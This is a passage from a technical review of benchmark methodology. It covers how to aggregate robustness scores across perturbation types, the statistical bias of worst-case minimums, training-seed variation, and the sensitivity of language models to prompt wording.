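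They defend the maximum because a mean assumes that all eight faults are equally common, and they do not know how often each occurs. They also tried effective robustness, which ranked the same model first as the mean ratio did on every dataset, but it relies on a fitted line, which they consider fragile with so few models.

### Combining ranks

Rank-based methods avoid the choice of scale by using only the order of the models in each column. Colombo, Noiry and colleagues (2022), in *What are the best systems?*, illustrate the problem with three systems and six tasks on different scales, where lower scores are better:

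| System | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Task 5 | Task 6 | Sum of scores | Sum of ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 | 5 | 10 | 0.02 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 16.72 | 13 |
| B | 0.1 | 4 | 13 | 0.01 | 2.2 | 0.3 | 19.61 | 12 |
| C | 0.0 | 3 | 15 | 0.03 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 20.23 | 11 |

A has the best total score and C has the worst, but total rank reverses this order. Task 3 has the largest scores, so it dominates the total score, and C is best on three of the other five tasks.

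The *Borda count* gives a model one point for every model it beats in a column and sums the points across columns. *Mean win rate* is the share of models that a model equals or beats in a column, averaged across columns. Without ties, the two produce the same ranking. *Pairwise majority* compares two models at a time, and the one that does better in more columns wins.

Accuracies on perturbation types already share a scale, so there is less reason to use ranks for them. Ranks also remove information that a user may need. For example, A is ahead of B on noise, blur and fog, so all three rules put A first, and would even if A's accuracy on JPEG images were zero.

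Another weakness of Borda count and mean win rate is that the order of two models can depend on which others are in the table. Suppose three more methods join A and B (the pair from the earlier sections), all of them worse than both on noise, blur and fog but between the two on JPEG images. Under Borda count, A now gets four points on each of the first three types and none on JPEG, for a total of 12. B gets three points on each of the first three and four on JPEG, for a total of 13. B has moved ahead of A because of three methods that are worse than B on all four types.

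Pairwise majority avoids this, since A still beats B on three of the four types. However, it can fail to produce a ranking. If three methods rank X, Y, Z on noise; Y, Z, X on blur; and Z, X, Y on fog, then X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X, each on two of the three types.

Colombo and colleagues favour the Kemeny consensus, the ranking with the fewest pairwise disagreements with the rankings in the individual columns. Because it is hard to compute, they approximate it with the Borda count. They simulated 20 systems on 20 tasks and reversed the true order on some of the tasks. Depending on the setting, reversing two, three or five tasks was enough to make the ranking by mean score almost completely wrong. A two-stage Borda count, first over test items and then over tasks, did not break down until 10 or 11 tasks were reversed. The test favours ranks because, in the settings where the mean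 failed after so few reversals, scores on the reversed tasks were also more widely spread than scores on the others.

### How many columns it takes to rig a ranking

The rules also differ in how easily a developer can manipulate them. Gordienko and colleagues treat each dataset in a benchmark as a voter and each model as a candidate, so training on a test dataset is like bribing a voter to move a candidate up. They calculate the smallest number of datasets a developer would have to train on to put a chosen model first. If the voters are perturbation types instead of datasets, this is the number of supposedly held-out types that would have to leak into training.

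B, for example, trails A by 26 points in total over the four types. If training on any one type raised B's accuracy on it to 100%, B would gain at least 30 points and overtake A on average. Under pairwise majority, leaking noise, blur or fog would only produce a tie, with each model winning two types.

Gordienko and colleagues applied the calculation to two sets of language-model results. One covers 22 models on the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and the other covers 4,507 models on the 24 reasoning tasks of BIG-Bench Hard. For each model, they calculated how many datasets were required to put it first, and the table gives the median.

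| Rule | MMLU, of 57 | BIG-Bench Hard, of 24 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 16 (28%) | 13 (54%) |
| Median score | 23 (40%) | 12 (50%) |
| Pairwise majority | 29 (51%) | 12 (50%) |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 (78%) | 22 (92%) |

Mean win rate is the hardest to manipulate on both benchmarks. It gives first place on a task the same value whatever the margin, so a middling model has to come first on most tasks. With a mean, a perfect score on one task can beat the leader's score by a wide margin and make up for losses elsewhere. The mean is the easiest to manipulate on MMLU, but on BIG-Bench Hard the median and pairwise majority need one task fewer.

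The typical model in these tables is far from first place, but manipulation is more tempting when a model is near the top. Gordienko and colleagues therefore also counted the models that could reach first place with at most five datasets. On MMLU, 14% of models could do so under the mean and 5% under both mean win rate and pairwise majority, but with only 22 models the confidence intervals overlap widely. On BIG-Bench Hard, the shares were 0.98% under the mean, 0.49% under mean win rate and 0.33% under pairwise majority. Mean win rate is therefore not clearly the safest rule for models that are already competitive.

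The calculation assumes that training on a dataset gives the model a perfect score on it and does not change the model's other scores. Real leaks may raise the score less, and they can lower performance on other tasks. The second assumption is especially doubtful for perturbations, since training on Gaussian noise usually helps with shot noise too. One leaked perturbation type could raise several scores.

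HELM, a collection of language-model tests and the source of the MMLU results, originally ranked models by mean win rate because its tasks use different metrics. A 2025 edition, HELM Capabilities, used mean scores instead. Its developers objected that win rates depend on which other models are in the table and can change with small differences in score.

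## Sampling error and training variation in worst-case scores

Every accuracy in a score matrix is estimated from a limited number of test inputs and usually a single trained model. In an average over perturbation types, scores that are too high by chance partly cancel scores that are too low. Errors do not cancel this way in a minimum, which is often a score that chance has lowered.

### Why the minimum is too low on average

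Suppose a model's true accuracy is 80% on each of 15 perturbation types, and an evaluator tests each type on a separate set of 1,000 inputs. The standard error of each measured accuracy is √(0.8 × 0.2/1,000), or about 1.3 points. The lowest of 15 independent, normally distributed scores is on average 1.74 standard errors below the true value, so the expected minimum is about 77.8%, which is 2.2 points too low. The minimum would exceed 80% only if the evaluator overestimated the accuracy on all 15 types.

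*Estimating the Maximum Expected Value* (van Hasselt, 2013) states the general result for maxima. For minima, if each estimate is right on average, their minimum is on average no higher than the true minimum. The two are equal only if the truly worst type always gets the lowest score. For M independent estimates, whatever their distributions, the gap cannot exceed √((M − 1)/M × sum of the variances). In the example this limit is 4.7 points, about twice the actual gap. The paper also cites an experiment by Varma and Simon on a classifier whose true error was 50%, where the lowest error measured over a range of settings was 41.7%.

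The error is larger when a model's accuracies on the different types are closer together. If a model is much worse on fog than on anything else, fog will have the lowest score in almost every test, and the measured minimum will be nearly right on average. This puts models with even performance at a disadvantage. For example, a model with a true accuracy of 80% on all 15 types has a higher true minimum than one with 78.5% on fog and 90% on the other 14. But with 1,000 inputs per type, the first model's measured minimum averages 77.8%, against 78.5% for the second, and sampling noise alone would reverse their ranking about two-thirds of the time.

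Most corruption benchmarks apply every perturbation to the same inputs, which reduces the average downward error in the minimum. If the test set happens to contain many difficult images, all 15 accuracies fall together, but such shared error is as likely to raise the minimum as to lower it. Only the part of the error that differs between types lowers the minimum on average. If ρ is the correlation between a model's results on any two types across the inputs, the average downward error in the example is 2.2 × √(1 − ρ) points. It falls to 1.6 points when ρ is 0.5 and to zero when the model gets the same images wrong under every type. However, the standard deviation of the minimum across test sets rises from 0.7 points with separate inputs to 1.0 when ρ is 0.5.

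Per-input worst-case accuracy avoids this problem if the perturbed images are fixed, because it is then an average over inputs with the usual standard error.

### Benchmarks of different length

Noise lowers the minimum further when a benchmark contains more types. The table shows the expected error, in percentage points, when the true accuracy is 80% on every type and the inputs are independent.

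| Perturbation types | 1,000 inputs per type | 15,000 inputs divided among the types |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| 15 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 50 | 2.8 | 5.2 |

With 15,000 inputs in total, the same model would have an expected minimum accuracy of 79.2% on a benchmark with five perturbation types and 74.8% on one with 50, even though it is equally accurate on every type.

Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, found the same effect in measures of how much a model's performance differs between groups of people. They simulated 5,000 people divided equally into 5 to 150 groups. On average, the measured gap between the best and worst groups was larger than the true gap, and the excess grew with the number of groups. A model's performance could therefore appear to vary more across 40 language groups than across 15 age groups when the true differences were the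 same. They attribute the growth to dividing a fixed sample equally, and note that the pattern may not hold for a few groups of very unequal size.

### The opposite error for untested types

The minimum can also overestimate worst-case accuracy on perturbations outside the test, an error the worst-plus-gap measure tries to correct. Suppose the true accuracies on all possible perturbations are spread evenly between 60% and 90%. The lowest accuracy then averages 65% among five randomly chosen types and about 62% among 15, but a user could still encounter a type on which the model's accuracy is only 60%.

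Testing more inputs per type reduces the error from noise but not this one. Testing more types reduces this error but, with the same total number of inputs, increases the error from noise. Leaving the downward error uncorrected as a safety margin for untested perturbations would be a mistake, because the largest and most careful test would have the smallest margin.

### Three training seeds in SensorFault-Bench

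Sampling error is how much a score would vary if the evaluator tested the same model on new inputs. Retraining the model can change the score much more. *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* repeats its training and hyperparameter search with three random seeds, keeping the data split and test sampling fixed.

The next table gives results for the Beijing air-quality data. Columns two to four describe PatchTST, one of seven forecasting models. The last two columns give the average change in the worst degradation ratio from fault augmentation, which trains on related faults. A negative number is an improvement.

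| Seed | Clean error | Worst ratio | Rank by worst ratio | Effect of fault augmentation, five models | Effect without PatchTST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 0.338 | 1.376 | 5th | −0.039 | −0.033 |
| 1001 | 0.333 | 3.460 | 7th | −0.218 | −0.018 |
| 1002 | 0.330 | 1.347 | 4th | +0.009 | −0.029 |

With the second seed, the worst fault multiplied PatchTST's error by almost 3.5, but a developer could not have predicted this from the clean error. Sampling error is too small to explain the jump. When the researchers kept the original trained models and drew new test windows and faults, no model's worst ratio on this dataset changed by more than 0.106.

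The jump seems to come from hyperparameter settings that perform almost equally well on clean data. For the second seed, 14 PatchTST configurations had a clean validation loss within 3% of the best. Four combined a wide internal representation with a high learning rate. Their worst fault was a spike, a single extreme reading, and their worst ratios averaged 2.388. The other ten had noise as their worst fault, and their worst ratios averaged 1.332. The configuration with the best validation loss had the ratio of 3.460, while the runner-up, with a loss only 0.72% higher, had a ratio of 1.332. The comparison was exploratory, and the configurations also differed in other settings.

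The effect of fault augmentation changes sign between seeds because of PatchTST. With the second seed, augmentation reduced PatchTST's ratio from 3.460 to 2.445, mostly because the ratio without augmentation was so high. With the third seed, it increased the ratio by 0.161. Averaging several models had an even less stable effect. It increased the mean worst ratio by 0.007 and 0.092 with two of the seeds but reduced it by 0.422 with the second, more than any other method did, so a paper that used only the second seed would have recommended averaging.

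Most of the results were more stable. Five models were retrained on four datasets, and in 18 of these 20 combinations the worst ratio varied by at most 0.118 across seeds. On each dataset, the model with the lowest clean error was the same for every seed, as were the models with the lowest worst ratio and the lowest worst error. The lower ranks were less reliable. For example, TSMixer ranked fifth, second and last by worst ratio on wind power, depending on the seed. These results are therefore better evidence for which model ranks first on these datasets than for the order of the models in the middle.

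### Choosing on one half and scoring on the other

An evaluator can avoid using the same lucky or unlucky results to choose the worst type and to score it. The procedure has four steps:

1. Divide the test inputs at random into two halves, keeping all perturbed versions of an input in the same half.
2. Find the perturbation type with the lowest accuracy on the first half.
3. Record the model's accuracy on that type in the second half.
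4. Swap the halves, repeat, and average the two figures.

If all 15 types have a true accuracy of 80%, this estimate is 80% on average. If the accuracies differ, the estimate is too high on average, because noise in the first half can lead the evaluator to choose a type that is not the worst. Van Hasselt proves that this error can be larger than the one it replaces.

For example, suppose the true accuracy is 78% on fog and 80% on the other 14 types, again with 1,000 independent inputs per type. With 500 inputs in each half, the evaluator picks fog only about 31% of the time, so the expected result is 79.4%, or 1.4 points too high. The plain minimum over all the inputs would be about 0.7 points too low on average.

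An evaluator can also split the inputs into more parts, such as ten, then choose the worst type on nine and score it on the tenth, rotating through all ten. Compared with a two-part split, this picks the right type more often but gives a noisier score. Choosing on one part and scoring on the other nine has the opposite effects. No method is unbiased in general, even for normally distributed scores, so the choice of method should depend on which error is worse. The plain minimum is more cautious for claiming that a model reaches some accuracy on every tested type. Splitting is better for showing that a model has a real weakness, because it does not exaggerate the weakness on average.

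### Intervals for a minimum

The bootstrap is a common way to estimate a score's uncertainty. The evaluator draws a new sample of the same size from the test inputs, with replacement, keeping each input's results under all types together. They recompute the minimum, repeat this a few thousand times, and take the range containing the middle 95% of the minimums.

This simple version can fail badly for a minimum. The original scores already contain noise, and resampling adds more, so the resampled minimums are even lower than the original one. In the example with 15 types at 80% and independent inputs, the resampled minimums average about 76.9%, and the interval would almost never contain the true minimum of 80%.

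Lum and colleagues showed a similar failure for the variance of accuracy across groups. In one simulation, 100 groups of 50 people all had a true accuracy of 80%, so the true variance was zero. None of the 95% bootstrap intervals from 1,000 simulated datasets contained zero. They corrected the variance by subtracting the average sampling variance of the group scores, but the intervals still never contained zero because of the noise from resampling. When they subtracted that noise as well, 99.7% of the intervals contained the true value. In a second simulation, where true accuracy ranged from 10% to 90%, the share of intervals containing the true variance rose from 15.4% without a correction to 67.6% with the first and 94.9% with both.

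This double correction applies to the variance, not the minimum, but it can still help an evaluator decide whether the types differ at all. If the corrected variance is close to zero, the "worst" type may have scored lowest only by chance. The formula assumes independent errors across scores, so it subtracts too much when the types share test inputs and their results are positively correlated.

An evaluator can compute a cautious interval for the minimum without resampling. If the measured minimum is 77.8%, the evaluator finds the lower limit by subtracting 1.645 standard errors from each type's accuracy and taking the lowest result, about 75.6%. This limit is above the true minimum at most 5% of the time, because that can happen only if the result for the truly worst type is too high. An error on any of the 15 types could make the upper limit too low, so the evaluator divides the 5% by 15,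 adds the corresponding 2.71 or so standard errors to each accuracy, and again takes the lowest result, about 81.4%. The true minimum is between the two limits with at least 90% confidence, whether or not the types share inputs.

An interval reflects only the variation from whatever the evaluator resampled. SensorFault-Bench computes its intervals for individual models by resampling test windows, and those for robustness methods by resampling the five models. Neither kind of interval accounts for variation from retraining. For fault augmentation on the air-quality data, the first seed gave an average effect of −0.039, with an interval from −0.062 to −0.011. The other two seeds gave effects of −0.218 and +0.009, which lie outside that interval.

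### Paired differences and repeated training

When two models are tested on the same inputs, the evaluator should compare their results input by input. Suppose both have 80% accuracy in fog. If each is tested on a different set of 1,000 images, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is 1.8 percentage points. If both are tested on the same 1,000 images and their per-image results have a correlation of 0.7, the standard error falls to about 1.0 point, because difficult images lower both scores.

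To compare two models' minimum scores, the evaluator can draw a bootstrap sample of inputs, compute both minimums on it, subtract one from the other, and repeat. Using the same sample for both models accounts for inputs that are hard for both. But the downward error in the minimums cancels only if it is similar for the two models, and it may not be, as the earlier comparison of an even and an uneven model showed. Reporting the paired difference on each perturbation type also helps, because that difference doesn't involve a minimum.

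SensorFault-Bench compares each robustness method with its own baseline model, trained with the same seed. This removes differences between architectures and datasets but not luck in training, as the reduction from 3.460 to 2.445 shows, so the comparison also needs several seeds. An evaluator can proceed as follows:

1. Repeat the whole procedure for each seed, including the hyperparameter search.
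2. Compute each model's worst-case score separately for each seed.
3. Subtract the baseline's score for the same seed.
4. Publish every difference, with the median and the range.

The worst-case score depends on whether the evaluator averages over seeds before or after taking the minimum. Suppose a method has 60% accuracy on noise and 80% on fog with one seed, and the reverse with another (invented figures). Each trained model has a minimum of 60%, so the average of the minimums is also 60%. If the evaluator averages over seeds first, accuracy is 70% on both perturbation types, and the minimum is therefore 70%. The score is higher because neither type is consistently weak, but a user who deploys either model will get 60% accuracy on one type.

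A median over architectures can also limit the influence of one model. On the air-quality data, the median effect of fault augmentation over the five models is −0.049, −0.023 and −0.023 for the three seeds, so it does not change sign. However, the median does not show the increase of 0.161 for PatchTST, which is a reason to publish the separate results.

Repeated training takes a lot of computation, and a few seeds can still miss a rare failure. The two extra seeds in SensorFault-Bench took about 1,343 GPU-hours. If one training run in ten produces a fragile model, there is a 73% chance that three runs will produce none. Developers can also check for fragility without further training by testing all the configurations from the search whose clean validation loss is close to the lowest. For PatchTST, the worst ratios of these configurations ranged from 1.284 to 3.460 within a single seed. The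 developer should not then choose the configuration with the best ratio, because the faults would no longer be held out.

### The worst subpopulation in a fixed dataset

The worst case may fall outside the perturbation types that the evaluator listed. For instance, a model may do well overall on dark images and on images from old cameras, but fail on dark images from old cameras. Some estimators search a fixed dataset for the worst subpopulation of at least a given size.

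Li, Namkoong and Xia, in *Evaluating model performance under worst-case subpopulations* (2021), ask the evaluator to choose a set of attributes Z, such as age or image brightness, and a minimum share α of the population. They then estimate the highest average loss over all subpopulations that can be defined by Z and make up at least that share. If μ(Z) is the model's expected loss for inputs with attributes Z, this worst-case loss is

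W = minimum over η of {η + (1/α) × average of max(μ(Z) − η, 0)}

The best value of η is the cut-off between the worst α share of inputs and the rest, so W is the mean of μ(Z) over that share. For example, if an evaluator pools equal numbers of results from 15 perturbation types, uses the type as Z and sets α to 20%, W is the mean loss on the worst three types.

The evaluator observes only individual losses and has to estimate μ(Z) from them. Li and colleagues divide the data in two. They train a second model on the first part to predict the loss from Z, then use its predictions on the second part in the formula for W. They then swap the parts and average the results. If they instead took the 20% of inputs with the highest losses, a classifier with 80% accuracy would always have zero accuracy on that group, because it is wrong on 20% of all inputs.

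Their guarantees limit how far this estimate is likely to be from the true W with a finite number of inputs. They require bounded losses and inputs that were drawn independently from one population and not used to train the model under evaluation. The limit also depends on how well the second model can predict the loss, and it is proportional to 1/α, so it is four times as wide for a subpopulation of 5% as for one of 20%. An evaluator who can't decide on a share can instead set a maximum acceptable loss and estimate the smallest share for which W stays within it. A small share is good because it means the model performs acceptably even on small groups.

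Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2021), in *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift*, find the subsample on which a model performs worst when the evaluator chooses which variables' distributions may change and which must stay fixed. For example, a hospital may want to know how a diagnostic model would perform if doctors ordered a certain test more or less often for the same kinds of patients. In a real diagnostic dataset, the worst 60% of patients had a very different age distribution from the full sample when all features could shift, but the same age distribution when only test ordering could shift.

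The method also trains models to predict the loss, and errors in those predictions would bias a simple estimate. Subbaswamy and colleagues correct for this by comparing predicted and observed losses on data that the prediction models did not train on. Under their stated conditions, the estimation error shrinks in proportion to 1/√N for N inputs, and they can calculate confidence intervals.

These guarantees apply to one trained model, so they do not cover variation between training seeds. They also cover only changes in how often situations already in the dataset occur. Subbaswamy and colleagues point out that data from an emergency department cannot reliably show how a model will perform in intensive care, where events occur that an emergency department never records. Similarly, one cannot estimate a model's accuracy in fog by reweighting clear photographs.

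## Prompt wording as a set of perturbations

A user can ask a language model the same question in many ways. They may misspell a word, number the answer options 1 to 4 instead of A to D, or write "work out" instead of "calculate". As with images, an evaluator who tests such variants has to choose which perturbation types to include and how to combine the scores. However, the evaluator usually can't hold a type out of training, because someone else trained the model and did not publish the data.

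### Held-out wording without a known training set

Dhar and colleagues note in their review that undisclosed training data make it hard to establish whether a model has seen a test item or to tell memorisation from generalisation. A large model has probably trained on most ordinary kinds of variation, because web text contains typing errors, quizzes in many layouts and several phrasings of popular questions, just as image collections from the web already contain blur. Fomin could hold out whole datasets of prompts because he trained the classifiers himself, but he could not control what the language models that supplied their inputs had been trained on.

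The closest substitute is wording written after the model was trained. *State of What Art?* (Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) tested models on 14 tasks, using 7 to 12 instructions per task that other researchers had written after the models' training. The models' rankings still varied with the instruction. Agreement between rankings ranged from 0.32 to 0.91 across tasks, where 1 means that every instruction gives the same ranking. Although the exact sentences were new to the models, rewording an instruction was not a new type of perturbation.

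Evaluators have no split to report, so they report their list of prompt variants instead. The results can show how much accuracy changed across those wordings, but not whether the model can handle kinds of wording that were absent from its training.

### Formats, instructions and questions

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, changed only the format of prompts, varying the capitalisation of labels such as "Passage" and "Answer", the punctuation after them, the spacing between fields and the numbering of options. They sampled ten formats for each of 53 tasks and reported the spread, the highest accuracy minus the lowest.

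Testing every format on every question would take too many model calls. The FormatSpread program therefore uses half of its model calls to find the best format and half to find the worst. After each small batch of questions, it updates its estimate for the format it tested and picks a promising one for the next batch.

The median spread was 7.5 percentage points, and the largest, for LLaMA-2-13B, was 76 points. With 320 formats, GPT-3.5 had a median spread of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56. Part of a typical spread is sampling error. Ten formats with the same true accuracy of 80%, each tested on 1,000 separate questions, would still have an average measured spread of about 3.9 points.

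Format also affected comparisons between models. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led by at least two points under one format, there was a 14% chance that the other led by at least two points under a different format. In 76% of these reversals, both leads were statistically significant.

Mizrahi and colleagues reworded the task instructions instead. For 25 tasks they collected about 200 paraphrases per task and tested up to 16 open models on 100 questions with each. They recommend the average accuracy to people who develop language models, and the maximum to people who build an application around one fixed instruction and can choose the best. They also define a combined score:

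combined score = maximum × [1 − (maximum − average)]

On a rhyming task, Falcon-7B tied for the highest maximum accuracy, 0.74, but its average accuracy was only 0.17, which gives it a combined score of about 0.32. A model with a maximum of 0.50 and an average of 0.45 would score higher, at 0.48. Because the best of 200 instructions scores highest partly by chance, Mizrahi and colleagues advise developers to check it on new questions.

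Both studies apply each format or instruction to a whole test set and compare the resulting accuracies. In *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models*, Cao, Cai and colleagues (2024) instead looked for the worst wording of each request separately. This is the counterpart of per-input worst-case accuracy. They wrote ten paraphrases of each request and scored the answers by win rate, the estimated probability that a judge (GPT-4 Turbo) prefers the model's answer to GPT-4 Turbo's own.

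| Model | Original wording | Average of 11 wordings | Worst wording of each request | Best wording of each request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-1.1-7B | 29.6 | 31.0 | 8.7 | 62.4 |
| Llama-2-70B | 32.2 | 29.2 | 9.4 | 54.9 |
| Llama-2-13B | 27.5 | 24.0 | 4.8 | 52.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 24.6 | 21.8 | 4.2 | 45.3 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 17.5 | 20.0 | 5.4 | 39.9 |
| Llama-2-7B | 25.6 | 19.5 | 5.4 | 43.5 |
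| Gemma-1.1-2B | 16.3 | 15.3 | 4.4 | 36.6 |

Gemma-1.1-7B has the highest average score, but Llama-2-70B has the highest worst-case score. Mistral-7B ranks fourth by average score but last by worst-case score.

The worst-case score also depends on how many wordings the evaluator tries. For Llama-2-70B, it was 29.2 with one wording, 21.0 with two, 14.0 with five and 9.4 with all 11. Cao and colleagues could not find a set of generally bad wordings, and the three Llama models had the same worst wording for only 2% of requests.

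### More recent models

All these figures come from models that developers have since replaced. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5 (with minimal reasoning), Claude Opus 4.5 and six open-weight models on six multiple-choice benchmarks. It used four groups of perturbations: word-level changes such as typos and split words, padding with quotation marks or blank lines, added context such as a persona, and paraphrasing. The table shows how many points of accuracy each model lost between the original prompt and the worst variant in each group, averaged over the benchmarks.

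| Model | Word-level changes | Padding | Added context | Paraphrases | Mean of the four groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 2.6 |
| GPT-5 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 | 5.1 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 3.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 | 4.2 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 9.3 | 7.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 4.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 7.1 | 10.5 | 5.3 | 0.0 | 5.7 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 6.6 |
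| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 | 11.5 |

GPT-5 lost the least of the eight models under padding and the most under paraphrasing. A study that tested only one of these groups could therefore present GPT-5 as either the most or the least robust model. The aggregation metric matters much less here. Ranking the models by largest loss instead of mean loss only swaps Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, whose largest losses differ by 0.05 points.

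Because GPT-5 had high accuracy on the original prompts, it may still answer more misspelt questions correctly than a small model that lost less.

When Romanou and colleagues ranked the six open-weight models by accuracy, a single perturbation changed the order in 63% of cases. This figure includes cases where only two neighbouring models swapped places, so it overstates how much the rankings differed. For prompts without worked examples, rank correlations with the original order were 0.63 to 0.67 for padding with quotation marks or newlines. Correlations were 0.87 to 0.91 for split words and extra spaces around punctuation, so these changes mostly left the order intact.

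*TrustDABench* (2026) covers newer models on data-analysis tasks. Claude Sonnet 5 was the most robust on average across two datasets, but GLM-5.2 led on one of them. Qwen3.7-Max came third on both, while several mid-ranked models changed rank between the two.

### Stable averages and unstable answers

Average accuracy can stay almost constant while many individual answers change. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng et al., 2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-4.1, on paraphrases of factual questions and maths problems. A model's average accuracy across all wordings was usually within five points of its accuracy on the original wording, and never more than 7.3 points away.

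On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the smallest differences in accuracy hid many changes on individual questions. Qwen 3 1.7B scored 16.9% both on the original wording and when Faghih and colleagues took its most frequent result across the wordings of each question. The two results differed on 23% of the questions, but accuracy stayed the same because the model gained about as many correct answers as it lost.

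The published figures also put an upper limit on GPT-4.1's per-input worst-case accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Its results differed between wordings on 15.05% of the problems. When two results for a problem differ, at least one is wrong, so GPT-4.1 solved at most 85.0% of the problems under every wording. Its average accuracy over the wordings was 89.7%, so the gap between average and worst case is at least 4.7 points. The same calculation gives a gap of at least 5.6 points for GPT-4o.

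Average accuracy can hide how much a model's answers depend on wording. Suppose a model always answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly, always gets 100 wrong, and answers the other 200 correctly under half of the possible wordings. If an evaluator picks one wording of each question at random, the expected accuracy is 80%, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.25)/1,000, or 0.7 points. The model would look very stable if the test were repeated with new wordings, although a user with unlucky phrasing could get wrong answers to 30% of the questions.

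Romanou and colleagues measure this instability with a brittleness score, which is the share of the variance in individual results that occurs between variants of the same question. If a model answers a question correctly under a fraction p of the variants, the variance for that question is p(1 − p). The score is the mean of these variances divided by the total variance, a(1 − a), where a is the overall accuracy. In the example, it is 0.05/0.16, or 31%. Romanou and colleagues report scores of about half for most of the open-weight models and more than a quarter for the two commercial ones.

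Model rankings seem more stable when the evaluator averages over many paraphrases. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) compares accuracy on the original questions with the distribution of accuracy over 1,000 samples of paraphrases. Faghih and colleagues report that it found accuracy dropped significantly while rankings stayed largely unchanged. In their own data, models with higher original accuracy generally answered more questions correctly under every wording, and original accuracy was a good guide to average accuracy. One wording is therefore often adequate for choosing a model by its average accuracy, but it is a poor guide to whether a particular answer will change when the question is rephrased.

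### Sensitivity that comes from the scoring

Some of the reported sensitivity comes from the scoring method. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models with 12 prompt templates. Many benchmarks score multiple-choice questions by comparing the probabilities the model assigns to the listed options, rather than by checking its written answer. When Hua and colleagues scored Gemma-2 this way on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, its accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When another language model judged whether the written answers were correct, the standard deviation fell to 0.5 points.

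The rankings of four open models also became more consistent. The mean rank correlation between templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92 on ARC-Challenge, but only from 0.15 to 0.50 on GPQA, a harder science test.

This weakens the earlier evidence on formats, since Sclar and colleagues mainly ranked options by probability. It matters less for the results of Cao and colleagues, who also used a language model as a judge. Individual answers also remain unstable. When human annotators checked Gemma-2's answers to 50 GPQA questions under all 12 templates, the answers were all correct or all wrong for only 52% of the questions. Hua and colleagues emphasise the strong overall agreement, but an evaluator who needs every wording to work would care more about the 48% of questions that the model answered correctly under some templates and wrongly under others.

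The wording of a judge's prompt can also matter. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reworded the judge's instructions in five ways and left the test questions unchanged. On SQuAD v2, a reading-comprehension dataset, the resulting rankings of four models had an average correlation of 0.18, and one model ranged from first place to fourth. Hua and colleagues had checked their scores with a second judge and with human annotators, and both supported the scores. Without such checks, switching to a judge may replace one source of instability with another.

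### Rewordings that change the question

A paraphrase, unlike blur on a photograph, can accidentally change the correct answer, so a model that answers the new question correctly is marked wrong. In *From Adversarial Arms Race to Model-centric Evaluation*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2023) asked people to check sentences that three automatic methods had altered to mislead classifiers. The checkers found only 25.5%, 20.0% and 31.5% of the three methods' sentences valid. In one film review, "love" had become "hate", but the label was still "positive".

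Even a low rate of bad paraphrases can distort a worst-case score. Suppose 5% of paraphrases change the question and the errors are independent. An average would include 5% bad items, but with ten paraphrases per question, about 40% of the questions would have at least one bad version, and a perfect model could fail on all of those questions.

Researchers check for this in several ways:

- Sclar and colleagues avoid the problem by leaving the words unchanged and varying only the layout.
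- Cao and colleagues had people review and correct every paraphrase.
- Faghih and colleagues used a language model to check that each paraphrase asked for the same information, and a second model to check that original and paraphrase implied each other. People then judged about 1,250 pairs and agreed with 92% to 98% of them, depending on the dataset.
- Romanou and colleagues asked whether the correct answer stayed the same and all the necessary information remained. They used a language model for a sample of every perturbation type and three experts for the riskiest types. Of the cases judged, 99.8% kept all the crucial information.

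Mizrahi and colleagues found that 90% of their automatic paraphrases were correct on one benchmark and 84% on another. Removing the incorrect ones hardly changed the model rankings, so they conclude that manual checking is unnecessary for their three summary metrics: the maximum, the average and the combination of the two. None of these depends much on a few very low scores, but a minimum does, so the conclusion does not carry over to it.

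The GSM8K results of Faghih and colleagues may contain some of this error. Six models with original accuracies above 93%, ranging from Qwen 3 8B to GPT-4.1, all lost a similar amount, between 4.3 and 6.3 points on average over the wordings. Taking the most frequent result for each problem brought all six back to within two points of their original accuracy. Either a small share of flawed paraphrases or occasional mistakes by the models would produce this pattern. Faghih and colleagues report that a stricter check with several judges did not change their conclusions. Another useful check is to count the paraphrases that every strong model gets wrong and have people read those first.

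A paraphrase can also keep the meaning but be harder to read. In *StabilityBench* (2026), accuracy rose with readability on both maths benchmarks, but the trend reversed on healthcare questions. Romanou and colleagues point out that paraphrases by a language model may be easier than human ones because they use more standard language. Small drops in accuracy on such paraphrases are therefore weak evidence of robustness to the less tidy questions that people write.

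### Random answers and the worst wording

Language models usually choose each word partly at random, so they can give different answers to the same prompt. An evaluator who tries each wording once may mistake this randomness for sensitivity to wording.

Suppose a model has a 90% chance of answering any question correctly, whatever the wording. If the evaluator asks 1,000 questions in 11 wordings each, the average accuracy will be about 90%, and the lowest accuracy for any one wording will be about 88.5%. But the model will answer only 31% of the questions correctly under all 11 wordings (0.9 to the power of 11). The average and the per-question worst case therefore differ by 59 points even though wording has no effect. Noise lowers a worst case taken question by question much more than one taken across whole test sets.

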